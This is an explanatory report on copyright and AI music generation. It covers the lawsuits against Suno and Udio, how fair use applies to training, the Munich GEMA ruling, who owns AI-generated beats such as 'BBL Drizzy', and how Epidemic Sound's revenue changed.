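A company's licence to train on music doesn't determine what customers can do with the tracks it generates. Mubert pays musicians for the samples behind its generator and supplies a licence certificate with each download, but it doesn't let people release tracks from its Render tool as songs on streaming services. That might not matter to a video maker, but a rapper who wants to release songs on those services would need a different tool.

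The labels argue for walled gardens because streaming services pay royalties from a shared pool. A generated song that can't leave the service where it was made can't earn a share of Spotify's payments or be used to fake streams. Customers can still pay to play with a famous song, and its owners get a cut. The arrangement also benefits the labels commercially by making AI music depend on catalogues they control.

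Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, has argued for "open studios, not walled gardens". The argument is strongest for people who use a generator as one tool among several. Someone who makes a drum part in Suno and wants to record a guitar over it needs to download the file. A ban on downloads would stop that person as well as fraudsters.

The poet Telisha Jones used Suno to turn poems into songs by an AI singer called Xania Monet, which reached several Billboard charts in 2025 and gained tens of millions of Spotify streams. Hallwood Media then offered a $3 million record deal. The dispute is hard to settle because a walled garden would have prevented those releases, keeping a new songwriter from finding an audience but also stopping the songs from drawing on the same royalty pool as everyone else's.

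Warner's deal with Udio allows no downloads, while its deal with Suno allows a limited number. Warner evidently accepts some exported songs if the service pays and restricts how many there are. Beat makers weren't party to either deal. As a side effect, Udio no longer competes in their market because its users can't download songs, but the better-funded Suno still does.

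## The labels and GEMA against Suno: the right to train

Warner settled its lawsuit in exchange for a licensing deal, but Universal and Sony are still suing Suno over the recordings used to train its earlier models. The dispute is about whether developers need permission to copy music for training. If they do, every developer of a music generator will have to pay for training data or manage without the most popular recordings, and will pass some of that cost on to the people who generate beats. Otherwise, developers won't need licences like Warner's for training.

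### From the 2024 complaint to a second lawsuit

The major record companies sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts in June 2024 and brought a similar case against Udio, according to Justia's *Record Companies File Lawsuits Against AI Music Generators*. They couldn't see what Suno had trained on, so they looked for traces of their recordings in the songs it generated. In UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the labels say they entered the lyrics of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" along with its decade and style, and Suno produced 29 songs that resembled it. The first two lines of one had almost the same melody as the original.

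In one of their examples, a Suno song called "Rains of Castamere" opened with the audio tag of the beat producer CashMoneyAP, whom the prompt hadn't mentioned. This is strong evidence that Suno trained on recordings with that tag. Those recordings may not have come from a beat store, since the tag also appears on releases by DaBaby and Pop Smoke.

The labels use these songs only as evidence that Suno copied their recordings for training. They don't currently claim that the songs themselves infringe. A mere sound-alike of Chuck Berry's record wouldn't infringe Universal's rights in the recording.

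That August, Suno (2024) responded that its product was "designed for originality" and pleaded fair use. It also conceded that its tens of millions of training recordings presumably included the labels' music, as PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) notes. Since then, the main question has been whether the copying was legal.

Universal has settled with Udio but remains a plaintiff against Suno, and the Massachusetts court has not yet ruled on fair use. After Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, some accounts implied that Universal had too. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) lists only Sony's cases as unsettled and predicts a ruling in the summer of 2026.

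In August 2026 Universal and Sony added a claim about how Suno obtained the recordings. YouTube gives each video a visible page address and a hidden address for the media file. It scrambles the hidden address with a formula, called the rolling cipher, that changes from time to time. Stream-ripping tools get past the cipher and download the file. In its answer of 1 September, Suno (2026) admitted that its training data included YouTube audio downloaded with one of these tools, YT-DLP, but denied that this broke the law.

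The YouTube claim could succeed even if training is fair use. The labels cite a 2024 appeals court decision that fair use doesn't guarantee people access to a work by their preferred technique. US law bans bypassing a measure that controls access to a work, but has no equivalent ban on bypassing one that only prevents copying, and Suno argues that the rolling cipher isn't an access control. Anyone can play most YouTube videos for free, which helps Suno's argument. The labels reply that viewers get access to a stream, while the cipher controls access to the file.

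The labels still have to prove their claim, but the Massachusetts court found it plausible enough to proceed, and the court hearing another suit over Suno's training adopted that reasoning, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026).

The labels got access to Suno's training data through the lawsuit. They said they had found recordings by artists including Billy Joel and Billie Eilish, according to Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Suno, Inc. et al* (2024). Their original case covers 560 recordings. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused to let them add 61,026 more and suggested a separate suit. They filed one on 18 September 2026 over 60,202 recordings.

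*Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the labels also accuse Suno of indirectly training v6 on unlicensed music. That would contradict Suno's account of how it trained the model.

Suno repeated its YT-DLP admission and its fair-use defence on 20 October, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Ten days later it asked Saylor to pause the new suit until a fair-use decision in the 2024 case. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports this request and the latest deadline in the 2024 case, 22 June 2027, for motions that could decide it without a trial. A fair-use ruling is therefore unlikely before the second half of that year.

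### How fair use applies to training

A US court deciding whether copying was fair considers four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on its market. It weighs them together, so neither side has to win on all four.

The closest precedents are two June 2025 rulings in cases about books, both by federal judges in California. William Alsup found that the AI company Anthropic could train its models on books, but could not rely on fair use to keep a library of pirated copies. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm. Neither ruling binds the court in Massachusetts.

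To argue that the purpose of Suno's copying weighs against fair use, the labels rely on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince. Under that decision, copying is less likely to be fair if the new work serves much the same purpose as the original, especially if the use is commercial. Suno copies music to sell music. Suno calls training a "back-end technological process, invisible to the public" and says it leads to a new product that doesn't infringe. US courts have accepted a similar argument from software developers who copied a program to learn how it worked and then wrote their own.

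Both sides have a point, because Suno is describing the training and the labels are describing what the finished model produces. Nobody listens to the recordings while the model trains on them, but a rapper can use the beats it later makes in the same way as leased ones. Alsup and Chhabria both found training highly transformative, meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose from reading. Their rulings help Suno, though the way it got the recordings looks like the piracy that hurt Anthropic.

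The nature of the work favours the labels because music is highly creative. But novels are too, and Anthropic and Meta won on training despite this factor.

Suno also copied whole recordings, which normally counts against fair use. A court can excuse this if the purpose requires it, as both California judges did for books. A model can't learn from fragments how a song develops over several minutes, so a company building a generator of complete songs has a good reason to use full recordings. A developer who only wanted to generate four-bar drum loops would find copying whole recordings harder to justify.

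Suno also argues in its defence that the labels are misusing their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music. If it proved this, the labels couldn't enforce those copyrights while the misuse continued. Suno's answer gives almost no details of the alleged misuse, so the strength of this defence is hard to judge.

### Does a flood of new music count as harm?

The effect on the market will likely be the hardest factor to decide. The least controversial type of harm is direct substitution, where people play a close copy instead of the original. Since the labels don't currently claim that Suno's songs infringe, they depend more on other types of harm.

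One harm the labels claim is the loss of licence fees. They say that Suno should have paid for training, and that advertisers and others can now generate a sound-alike instead of licensing a record. The argument about training fees may be circular, because Suno owed a fee only if it needed permission, which is what the court has to decide. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected authors' claims for lost training fees for similar reasons.

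The U.S. Copyright Office was more receptive in its May 2025 report on AI training. It considered unlicensed copying harder to defend where developers can realistically get licences. The labels are in a better position here than the authors were, since Suno itself now pays Warner, BMG and Believe for music to train on.

The labels' broader theory is market dilution. If Suno generated a million passable soul songs, together they could take listeners from the soul records it trained on, even if none copied an existing tune. The Copyright Office accepted that this can count as harm, but admitted that it was uncharted territory. It reasoned that the statute covers any effect on a work's potential market, and that AI generates material fast enough and on a large enough scale to dilute that market. Courts can consider the Office's view but don't have to follow it.

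Alsup rejected the theory. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. In his view, copyright law doesn't protect authors from that sort of competition.

Chhabria thought the comparison was poor, because a teacher's pupils can't turn out countless books with almost no effort. He expected dilution to defeat fair use in many cases, but the authors suing Meta had barely tried to prove it. He also thought dilution was more likely to hurt newcomers than famous writers. AI novels might not reduce sales of Agatha Christie's books, but they could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

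The amount of music Suno has added to the market will matter only if Saylor agrees with Chhabria rather than Alsup, and the labels will then need good data. In their complaint they allege that Suno has more than 12 million users and that some of its songs have reached 5 million streams. In the September suit they add that AI tracks made up more than half of daily uploads to the streaming service Deezer in July 2026. The upload figure is weak evidence without a count of plays. At the round rate used earlier, 5 million streams would take about $50,000 from the royalty pool, but one popular song is far from enough to show that the market has been damaged.

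The labels also have to link the harm to the copying. If v6 is as good as Suno says, and Suno made it without Universal's or Sony's recordings, much the same flood might have come without any copying of their music. The allegation that v6 depends on what Suno learned from unlicensed recordings therefore matters to their case on the older models too. If it is true, v6 is much weaker evidence that Suno didn't need those recordings.

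Suno also has an argument that Anthropic and Meta couldn't make. US law lets anyone hire a band to imitate a record, so Congress has already accepted competition from sound-alikes. The labels can answer that a band doesn't need to copy the recording to imitate it, but Suno copied recordings. I expect this to be one of the closer questions in the case.

Dilution is most plausible for music that listeners or buyers treat as interchangeable. A beginner selling type beats resembles Chhabria's unknown novelist much more than Universal does. But beat makers aren't plaintiffs in this case, and the labels will present evidence about their own recordings. The court could accept the dilution theory, which fits beat makers well, without any of them receiving money.

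### What 60,202 recordings could cost

A US copyright owner can ask for statutory damages, which the court sets within a fixed range for each work, instead of proving a loss. The usual range is $750 to $30,000. It rises to $150,000 for wilful infringement and can fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know that the copying was illegal. For the September suit, the totals would be:

| Basis | Per recording | Total for 60,202 recordings |
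|---|---|---|
| Innocent infringement | $200 | $12 million |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $45 million |
| Rate in Anthropic's book settlement | about $3,000 | $181 million |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $1.8 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $9 billion |

The ordinary minimum is less than two months of Suno's recurring revenue, while the wilful maximum is well above its $5.4 billion valuation. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, according to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). That settlement is a useful comparison, but it doesn't set a price for training, because it covered pirated copies after Alsup had found the training itself to be fair use.

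Suno would owe no copyright damages if it won on fair use. It also disputes whether the labels own all the recordings and registered them properly, so the number of works could fall. US law treats a compilation as one work for statutory damages, so if the court counted albums of 12 tracks each, 60,202 recordings would become about 5,000 works, and the range of statutory damages would be $3.8 million to $753 million. The labels can argue that the court should count each track separately, since people buy and stream tracks individually.

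To get more than $30,000 per work, the labels have to prove wilful infringement. They cite the early investor Antonio Rodriguez, who said he probably wouldn't have backed Suno if it had started with label deals, because it needed to build the product "without the constraints". His comment suggests at least one backer understood the legal risk, but it doesn't prove that Suno knew it was infringing. Suno can say it honestly believed its training was fair use. Suno's claim of innocent infringement looks weaker, because the labels say their YouTube uploads carried copyright notices.

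Other claims could increase the total. The 560 recordings in the original case could add as much as $84 million. The labels also want up to $2,500 for each time Suno bypassed YouTube's protection, which would come to about $151 million if Suno downloaded each recording in the new suit once. Suno trained on tens of millions of recordings, so many other owners could also sue.

### GEMA's case in Munich

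GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued Suno in Munich in January 2025 and won most of its case on 31 July 2026. Unlike the labels, GEMA represents compositions, so it could object to generated songs that copied a tune. The case concerned Suno's v3.5 and v4 models and the music of six well-known songs, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin".

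GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a style, but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They repeated the same prompt until they got a close match. This took four attempts for the easiest song and 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*.

Because the prompts hadn't supplied the tunes and Suno had trained on all six songs, the court concluded that the models had memorised them, meaning they had kept enough of each song to reproduce it rather than just learning general patterns. It compared this to an MP3, which discards detail but still contains a copy of the music. On this view, the models themselves contain illegal copies, so Suno infringed by storing the models on servers in Germany as well as by generating the songs.

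The evidence is strong for a song that appears after four attempts, but weaker for one that takes 176. Lyrics determine much of a song's rhythm, and repeated attempts may sometimes come close to a simple tune by chance. A good check would be to enter the lyrics of songs the model had never trained on and count how often their tunes appeared.

Courts also disagree about whether models contain copies. In November 2025 the High Court of England and Wales found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store its training images. That finding and a contrary finding about another model could both be correct, since some models memorise more than others.

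EU law has an exception that lets developers copy works for text and data mining. The Munich court refused to apply it, ruling that keeping a song inside a model went beyond analysing it and that stream-ripping from YouTube wasn't lawful access. It also held Suno responsible for the outputs, because such simple prompts didn't determine the music. It did not have to decide whether a user who released one of those songs would also be liable.

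Suno had trained the models in the United States, so the court applied US law to the training. It rejected fair use on all four factors and distinguished the Anthropic and Meta rulings because neither involved infringing outputs. On market harm, it reasoned that Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month of 2024, so even one close copy in every 176 prompts would matter. But that rate came from people who pasted in the lyrics of one particular song, so it can't be used to estimate how often a request for a trap instrumental produces a copy of an existing work.

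The court rejected one of GEMA's claims, that Suno had made the songs available to the public. Under German law, this means that people can get them whenever they choose, and the court didn't think this applied when getting a song could take up to 176 attempts. But GEMA won under a broader right of communication to the public.

The court ordered Suno to stop training on the six works, storing them in its models, offering those models in Germany and distributing the generated versions. Each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000. Suno also has to disclose related revenue since July 2023 and pay damages, though only for three of the songs and the chorus of a fourth. GEMA can enforce the main orders before the case is final if it puts up €150,000 in security for each.

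GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* overstates the judgment by presenting it as confirmation that AI companies need GEMA licences even under US law. US courts don't have to follow a German court's reading of fair use, and the judges wrote that "not all models memorize their training data". The judgment was also open to appeal. OpenAI has already appealed against the same court's November 2025 ruling for GEMA over song lyrics.

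Suno has since replaced v3.5 and v4 with v6, so the orders may have little immediate effect on its service. Beat makers also may not gain much from the court's reasoning, because the judges first had to find that each song was original enough for protection. Originality is easier to show for a famous chorus than for a common drum pattern.

### Other lawsuits

Moon (2026) reports in *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio* that Sony, the only major label without a Udio deal, sued Udio again in July 2026. The new case covers thousands of recordings. Sony filed it after a court refused to let it expand its original suit, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

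Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music are also suing Suno over training. According to PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music drop web-scraping company Bright Data* (2026), they dropped their claims against Bright Data in October, leaving Suno as the only defendant. The collecting societies SOCAN (Canada) and Koda (Denmark) have also sued Suno. *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026) reports that groups that own rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music did the same in November.

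The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and several other musicians have proposed a class action that accuses Suno of exploiting their identities, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued the labels Warner and Universal over the money from their AI settlements.

### What the outcome would do to generated beats

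A loss would raise Suno's costs, but the price of a beat might not change much. If Suno paid $181 million, based on the Anthropic rate, and recovered it from its 2 million subscribers over three years, each would pay about $2.50 more a month. For a Pro subscriber who uses all 20 downloads, that adds 13 cents to a track that now costs 40 to 50 cents. A beat maker charging $30 would hardly notice. If Suno paid $30,000 per recording, the extra charge would be about $25 a month, twice what the average subscriber pays now. Many subscribers would leave, and Suno might not survive.

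Even then, other companies could keep supplying generated beats. MusicGen was trained on licensed stock music, and Eleven Music has training agreements with rightsholders. An order against Suno's old models would have less effect now that Suno has replaced them, unless the labels prove their claim about v6. If Suno lost, the main effect would probably be to favour companies that can afford licences.

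A win for Suno would weaken the labels' bargaining position and could lead to cheaper services with fewer download limits. Existing contracts would still apply until they ended, so Suno's own limits might stay for a while. If Suno won on fair use but lost on the YouTube claim, developers would still need a lawful way to get recordings. Buying them might be affordable, since ten million tracks at $1 each would cost $10 million, a small fraction of the more than $400 million Suno raised in June. However, the sellers' terms could forbid training on the tracks.

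A general settlement would probably look like Warner's deal, with a share of revenue for the labels and limits on downloads. It would leave the fair-use question undecided for everyone else, including independent beat makers. Beat makers would have trouble suing because US law generally allows statutory damages only for works registered before the infringement began, or soon after publication. A producer who uploads dozens of unregistered beats would have to prove an actual loss from the training, and doing so could easily cost more than the beats ever earned.

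Open models are the hardest to control because a court can order a company to withdraw a service, but it can't easily recover weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. A ruling against Suno could still discourage companies from releasing new models trained on unlicensed music. The Munich court's reasoning could also affect websites that host weights, because if a model contains copies of songs, the website may be distributing them. Developers could reduce the risk by training on licensed or freely available recordings, which is most practical for models that make only drums, like TRIA.

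## "BBL Drizzy": who owns a beat built on an AI-generated song

A producer who uses a generator also needs to know who owns the output, whatever the courts decide about training. The best-known example is "BBL Drizzy", a joke song from April 2024. The comedian King Willonius wrote lyrics about a rumour that Drake had had a Brazilian butt lift, and used Udio to set them to 1970s-style soul music.

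The producer Metro Boomin, who was feuding with Drake, sped the song up, turned it into a beat and gave it away on 5 May. He offered $10,000 and another free beat to whoever rapped the best verse over it, as Fortune (2024) reports. On 24 May Drake used the sample himself, in his verse on Sexyy Red's "U My Everything".

### Clearing the sample

Willonius's lawyer, Donald Woodard, learned about the sample on the day the song came out, according to the *Billboard* report that Radio X republished. The two sides agreed on terms four days later. In Woodard's view, the recording was in the public domain because Udio had made it, and Drake and Sexyy Red therefore needed permission only for the lyrics. Willonius got a songwriting credit and a share of the composition, but Woodard didn't disclose the percentage.

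At the round rates used earlier, a million Spotify streams earn $2,500 for the composition and $10,000 for the recording. If Willonius, Drake and Sexyy Red split the lyricists' half of the composition equally, each would get about $417. The owner of an ordinary sampled record could also have asked for a share of the recording income, and even 10 per cent would be $1,000. Willonius may therefore have lost more by having no copyright in the recording than he earned from his lyrics.

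Metro Boomin asked for nothing, and his lawyer, Uwonda Carter, said he had no claim as long as the song used only Willonius's original. Complex described the sample as Metro Boomin's version, which would matter legally if that version included drums he had added.

Woodard and Carter, partners in the same firm, both described the deal as a precedent. It may guide other negotiators, but it was a private agreement and no court has ruled on it. Drake's side might have agreed to pay partly to avoid an argument.

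Metro Boomin's own remix went viral but never reached streaming services. His label, Republic Records, told him he would have to clear the sample first, and nobody knew what clearing an AI-generated song involved. Carter said he decided against a release because the process would be "the Wild, Wild West".

### Four layers of authorship

US copyright law probably treats each layer of the music differently:

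| Layer | Who made it | Likely US protection |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics of "BBL Drizzy" | Willonius | Yes, as part of the composition |
| Its melody, chords, singing and recorded sound | Udio | None, unless Willonius shaped them himself |
| The remix | Metro Boomin | Only what he added, such as new drums or a creative arrangement |
| Verses on "U My Everything" | Drake and Sexyy Red | Yes, both the words and the recorded performances |

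Willonius's copyright claim depends on his having written the lyrics. Complex's *AI App Used to Make "BBL Drizzy" Sued by RIAA* quotes him calling it a "misconception" that AI wrote the song. If Udio had written the lyrics too, Drake would probably have owed him nothing under copyright law. A producer who used separation software to remove the vocals and sampled only the instruments would also have had nothing of Willonius's to clear. The phrase "BBL Drizzy" is too short for copyright to protect on its own.

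Metro Boomin's contribution is harder to judge. Speeding up a recording is a mechanical change that probably adds no authorship, but programming a drum part can add some. His rights would also be weaker if he had used the lyrics without permission, because US law denies protection to any part of a new work that uses someone else's copyrighted material unlawfully. Giving the beat away didn't put his contributions in the public domain, though he would have little basis for objecting to rappers who accepted his invitation to use it.

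The generated sample doesn't affect Drake's and Sexyy Red's rights in their own verses. Anyone who copies the finished song also copies those verses, so the song's owners can still act against ordinary piracy.

### Why a prompt is not enough

This analysis relies mainly on *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), in which the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that copyright protects only what a human author contributes, and that with current technology a prompt alone doesn't give the user enough control over the output to count as its author. Courts can disagree with the Office, but it decides which works to register, and American authors normally need to apply for registration before they can sue.

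The Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. In a 1980s dispute over a sculpture, a court held that the organisation which ordered it could not claim authorship just by giving detailed suggestions. In another case, a man who told a printer exactly how to combine and relabel a set of maps was the author, because the printer only carried out his instructions. Someone who prompts a generator is more like the organisation that ordered the sculpture, since the generator fills in most of the details.

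To demonstrate this, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. Gemini filled in the cat's breed and pose, left out the detailed wood that the Office had requested and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different picture. A music prompt such as "Slow hip-hop beat, dusty drums, 90 beats per minute" leaves even more open, since it doesn't specify a single note of the bass line. The Office quotes Udio's own guide for users: "the same text describes an infinite number of possible audio tracks".

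A Suno subscriber who generates 500 beats and keeps one doesn't gain a copyright by doing so, because US copyright doesn't reward effort and the Copyright Office doesn't count choosing a single output as authorship. The law professor Daniel Gervais argued that a shopper who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset doesn't become the author of one by finding it in a gallery.

Other law professors, including Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, disagree about detailed prompts. They told the Office that a person should count as the author if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception. Supporters of this view also note that photographers and painters don't control everything. A wildlife photographer, for example, may leave a camera running and wait for an animal to walk past. The Office replies that the photographer still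 chooses the angle, location and exposure, and that the painter Jackson Pollock chose his colours and moved his own arm.

This reply is convincing for a one-line prompt, but less so when the user has spent an afternoon making small corrections. The Office acknowledges that tools for changing chosen parts of an output can give users control that prompts don't, and says it would judge the results case by case. It also says that its conclusion about prompts could change if the technology gave users much more control.

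Suno v6, released 20 months after the report, may test this. A user who asks it to give the chorus to a gospel choir is still only giving an instruction. Someone who moves notes in the score that YuE2 writes, or in a MIDI melody from Seeds, is making musical choices directly and has a better claim to those changes.

### What a producer can add

A user's own work remains protected if it is still recognisable in the output. The Office registered an image that an artist made by giving an AI system a hand-drawn picture of a mask and roses, because the drawing's outlines were clearly visible in the result. The registration covered the drawing but not the realistic lighting and texture the AI added. By the same logic, a producer who uploads an original guitar melody should keep the rights to it if it survives in the generated beat. If the generator makes the melody unrecognisable, the producer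 may have no claim to the result.

Copyright can also protect a creative arrangement of AI-generated material. The Copyright Office protected a comic book author's selection and arrangement of AI-generated images alongside her own text, but not the individual images. A beat maker who cuts up a dozen generated recordings and builds a new structure from them has a similar argument. Looping one generated melody over one drum pattern probably isn't enough, because the Office generally won't register a compilation of only two or three elements.

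A producer gets the clearest protection by recording or programming some of the parts. The protection covers only those parts, so someone else could still copy the generated melody. McBrearty (2026) similarly tells musicians in *Can I Copyright a Song I Made with AI?* that if a track is half human and half AI, the human half is protectable.

An applicant has to tell the Copyright Office about any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. If a producer conceals it, the registration may fail when they try to use it in court.

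### Thaler, Allen and Randy Travis

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler brought the main US case on AI authorship over the picture "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", naming his "Creativity Machine" as its author. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture, a federal appeals court agreed in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

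Thaler's defeat has limited reach because he had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture by itself, which left the courts no human contribution to assess. The appeals court, quoted in The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*, did not consider his argument that building and using the machine made him the author, because he had raised it too late. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) adds that the Supreme Court could still take up human authorship in another case.

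Jason Allen's case is closer to what beat makers do. Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a Midjourney image that won first place at the Colorado State Fair. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and Allen sued. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* reports that he accuses the Office of treating AI users more strictly than photographers. The government says he could have registered his Photoshop edits if he had given up his claim to the generated parts. The court had not ruled when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* in July 2026. A win for Allen would help producers who refine a beat through hundreds of prompts, but probably not someone who types one sentence.

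The Office has registered an AI-assisted recording by the country singer Randy Travis, who lost most of his singing voice after a stroke. A model built for the purpose helped create the vocal that Travis and his collaborators wanted. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Issues Report on Copyrightability of Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material* quotes the Office's reason, that the recording "used AI as a tool, not to generate expression". In "BBL Drizzy", by contrast, Udio supplied the tune, the performance and the accompaniment.

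### Britain and China

UK law has protected computer-generated works without a human author since 1988. The copyright lasts 50 years and belongs to whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for the work. For "BBL Drizzy", the owner could be Willonius, who typed the prompt, or Udio, which built and ran the generator. The U.S. Copyright Office found no British case that applied the rule to AI.

The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes removing this protection while keeping copyright for AI-assisted works, but Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) notes that the government has put off the final decision. Sound recordings have a separate copyright in Britain that doesn't require originality, so a generated recording might keep some protection even if the generated tune lost it.

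Chinese courts also require a human author, but at least one has made that requirement easier to meet. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an image made with Stable Diffusion because the user's choice of more than 150 prompts and later adjustments showed personal expression. The decision doesn't bind other Chinese courts. Still, a producer who refined a beat in the same way might be able to stop someone from copying it in Beijing but not in Los Angeles.

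### What an exclusive licence is worth

Suppose a producer generates a beat, changes nothing and sells an "exclusive licence" for $100. The contract can stop the producer from selling the beat to anyone else. Then a stranger uses separation software to extract the instrumental from the buyer's song and raps over it. The stranger never signed the contract, and in the US probably nobody owns a copyright that the stranger has infringed. The buyer bought the producer's promise not to resell the beat, which is worth something, but much less than the right to stop everyone else from using it.

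The producer has a similar problem with leases. If a rapper uses a human-made beat without paying, the producer can have the song taken down for copyright infringement. If the beat is fully AI-generated, the producer can enforce the lease against people who agreed to it, but may have no claim against someone who uses the preview without a lease.

The producer's claim to the usual half of the composition is also doubtful. A contract can require the artist to pay that share, but there may be no copyright in the music to support it. An artist who finds out that Suno made the whole beat has good reason to ask for better terms, especially if the producer presented the beat as original work.

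More expensive deals include warranties, which are contractual promises that certain facts are true. Labels, distributors and companies that license music for film and advertising commonly require the seller to promise that the music is original, that the seller controls the rights and that the music doesn't infringe anyone else's rights. The seller of a generated beat may breach the promise about control even if the beat infringes nothing and no third party ever complains.

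Sellers often have to cover the buyer's losses as well. Suppose an artist licenses a song to an advertiser for $10,000 and promises exclusive control of all the music. If the advertiser discovers that the beat is AI-generated and withdraws the advert, it may demand its fee back and the cost of re-editing. The artist may then try to recover the money from the beat maker, who earned $100 and can get little back from Suno.

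It is safer for a producer to disclose the generated parts and promise less. The producer can guarantee ownership of the drums and the arrangement, disclose that the melody came from a generator, and claim no copyright in the melody. Some buyers will refuse such a deal or pay less. Others will accept it if they mainly want assurance that nobody will sue them, though the producer can't be certain of that either.

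Records of how a song was made also help in a dispute. Spotify removed Willonius's original song after a man in Australia claimed to have made it 12 years earlier. Udio's data showed that Willonius had generated it there, but Spotify left the two of them to settle the dispute. A human beat maker can show a buyer the project file with its separate parts and edits, while someone who downloaded a finished AI-generated beat may have only a prompt history.

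### Buyers who don't need exclusivity

These problems affect the expensive end of the market most. A rapper who leases a beat for $30 already has no right to stop other artists from using it, and Sabrina Carpenter's "Espresso" became a hit with shared loops. For buyers of cheap leases, a generated beat without copyright may be no worse than what they use now, provided the generator's terms allow them to release it.

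Rappers who write and perform their own verses over a generated beat own the words and the recorded vocal, the parts of the song that most clearly belong to them, so a rival can copy the instrumental but not the whole song. The risk of copying is greater for an instrumental track, or for a song whose most valuable part is a generated riff.

The lack of copyright is an advantage to someone looking for a sample. Carter and Woodard both expect AI-generated samples to be cheaper than ordinary ones, because there is no recording to clear. Carter thinks the most threatened are "loop producers", who supply musical phrases to other producers in return for a share of the song. She puts their usual cut at 5 to 10 per cent or more, taken from the producer's side of the composition. If the cut is 10 per cent of the whole composition, a producer who used a generated loop instead would save $250 per million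 streams. Splice loops are already royalty-free, so the threat is greatest to people who negotiate for a share of each song.

AI is less likely to replace samples of famous records. The publishing executive Evan Bogart told *Billboard* that a generated sample can't replace a nostalgic one, such as the piece of Fergie's "Glamorous" in Jack Harlow's "First Class", because listeners bring their memories of the old song to the new one. But he thought AI could replace the obscure records that producers search through and chop up until nobody recognises them. A producer who chops up a generated recording that thoroughly may do enough creative work to own the new arrangement.

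## Epidemic Sound: background music for video

Someone who edits cooking videos also has little use for exclusive rights. The video needs two minutes of cheerful guitar that won't distract from the recipe, and hardly any viewer will wonder who played it. Production music is easier than beats to replace with AI-generated music because the buyer has no verse to fit over the track, rarely wants a particular artist, and can usually choose from hundreds of suitable tracks.

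Epidemic Sound, a Stockholm company founded in 2009, licenses background music for video. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that its catalogue has more than 50,000 tracks and that 70 per cent of the 300 biggest US YouTube channels use it. If video makers were replacing paid libraries with AI generators, the company's accounts should show signs of it.

### How a library sells background music

Many composers of production music belong to a collecting society such as GEMA and earn a royalty when a broadcaster uses their work. Epidemic instead buys tracks outright from musicians who don't belong to a society, for a one-off fee of $1,775 to $8,000 per track, according to Music Week's *Epidemic Sound creator economy report reveals demand for music*. It can therefore license the recording and the composition together, and no society will bill the video maker separately.

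Epidemic Sound pays musicians up front for a track, but they give up the usual royalties when it plays in videos. They also get half of what the track earns on music streaming services, plus a share of an annual bonus.

Most video makers subscribe, which gives them access to the whole catalogue while they pay. Others buy a licence for a single track. Epidemic also supplies music to shops and hotels, and releases its music on services such as Spotify.

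The company also makes money from YouTube videos that use its music without a licence, because it can claim compensation based on their advertising income. This depends on owning the copyright. A library of fully AI-generated tracks might be just as useful to a cooking channel, but in the US its owner probably couldn't make such claims.

### Have the customers left?

Epidemic's revenue fell by 5 per cent in 2025, to SEK 1,828 million, or roughly $183 million at ten kronor to the dollar. The details of the accounts suggest causes other than replacement by AI-generated music.

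| SEK million | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 1,921 | 1,828 | −5% |
| Sales to the largest customer | 434 | 318 | −27% |
| Sales to everyone else | 1,483 | 1,486 | 0% |
| Sales earned over time, including subscriptions | 1,049 | 1,049 | 0% |
| Sales earned at one moment, including single tracks and claims on unlicensed videos | 868 | 755 | −13% |

Lower sales to one unnamed customer account for the whole decline. Epidemic blames a change in how a large platform shares out royalties and a stronger krona, which reduces the value of sales made in dollars and euros. Excluding the currency effect, revenue rose 3 per cent, according to Epidemic Group (2026), as the company now calls itself.

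Subscriptions are the best test of whether video makers are leaving, and Epidemic says its subscription revenue grew. Single-track licences are harder to judge because the accounts combine them with claims on unlicensed videos. A buyer who needs one track has no subscription to cancel and could easily try a generator instead, so the 13 per cent fall may include some lost single-track sales.

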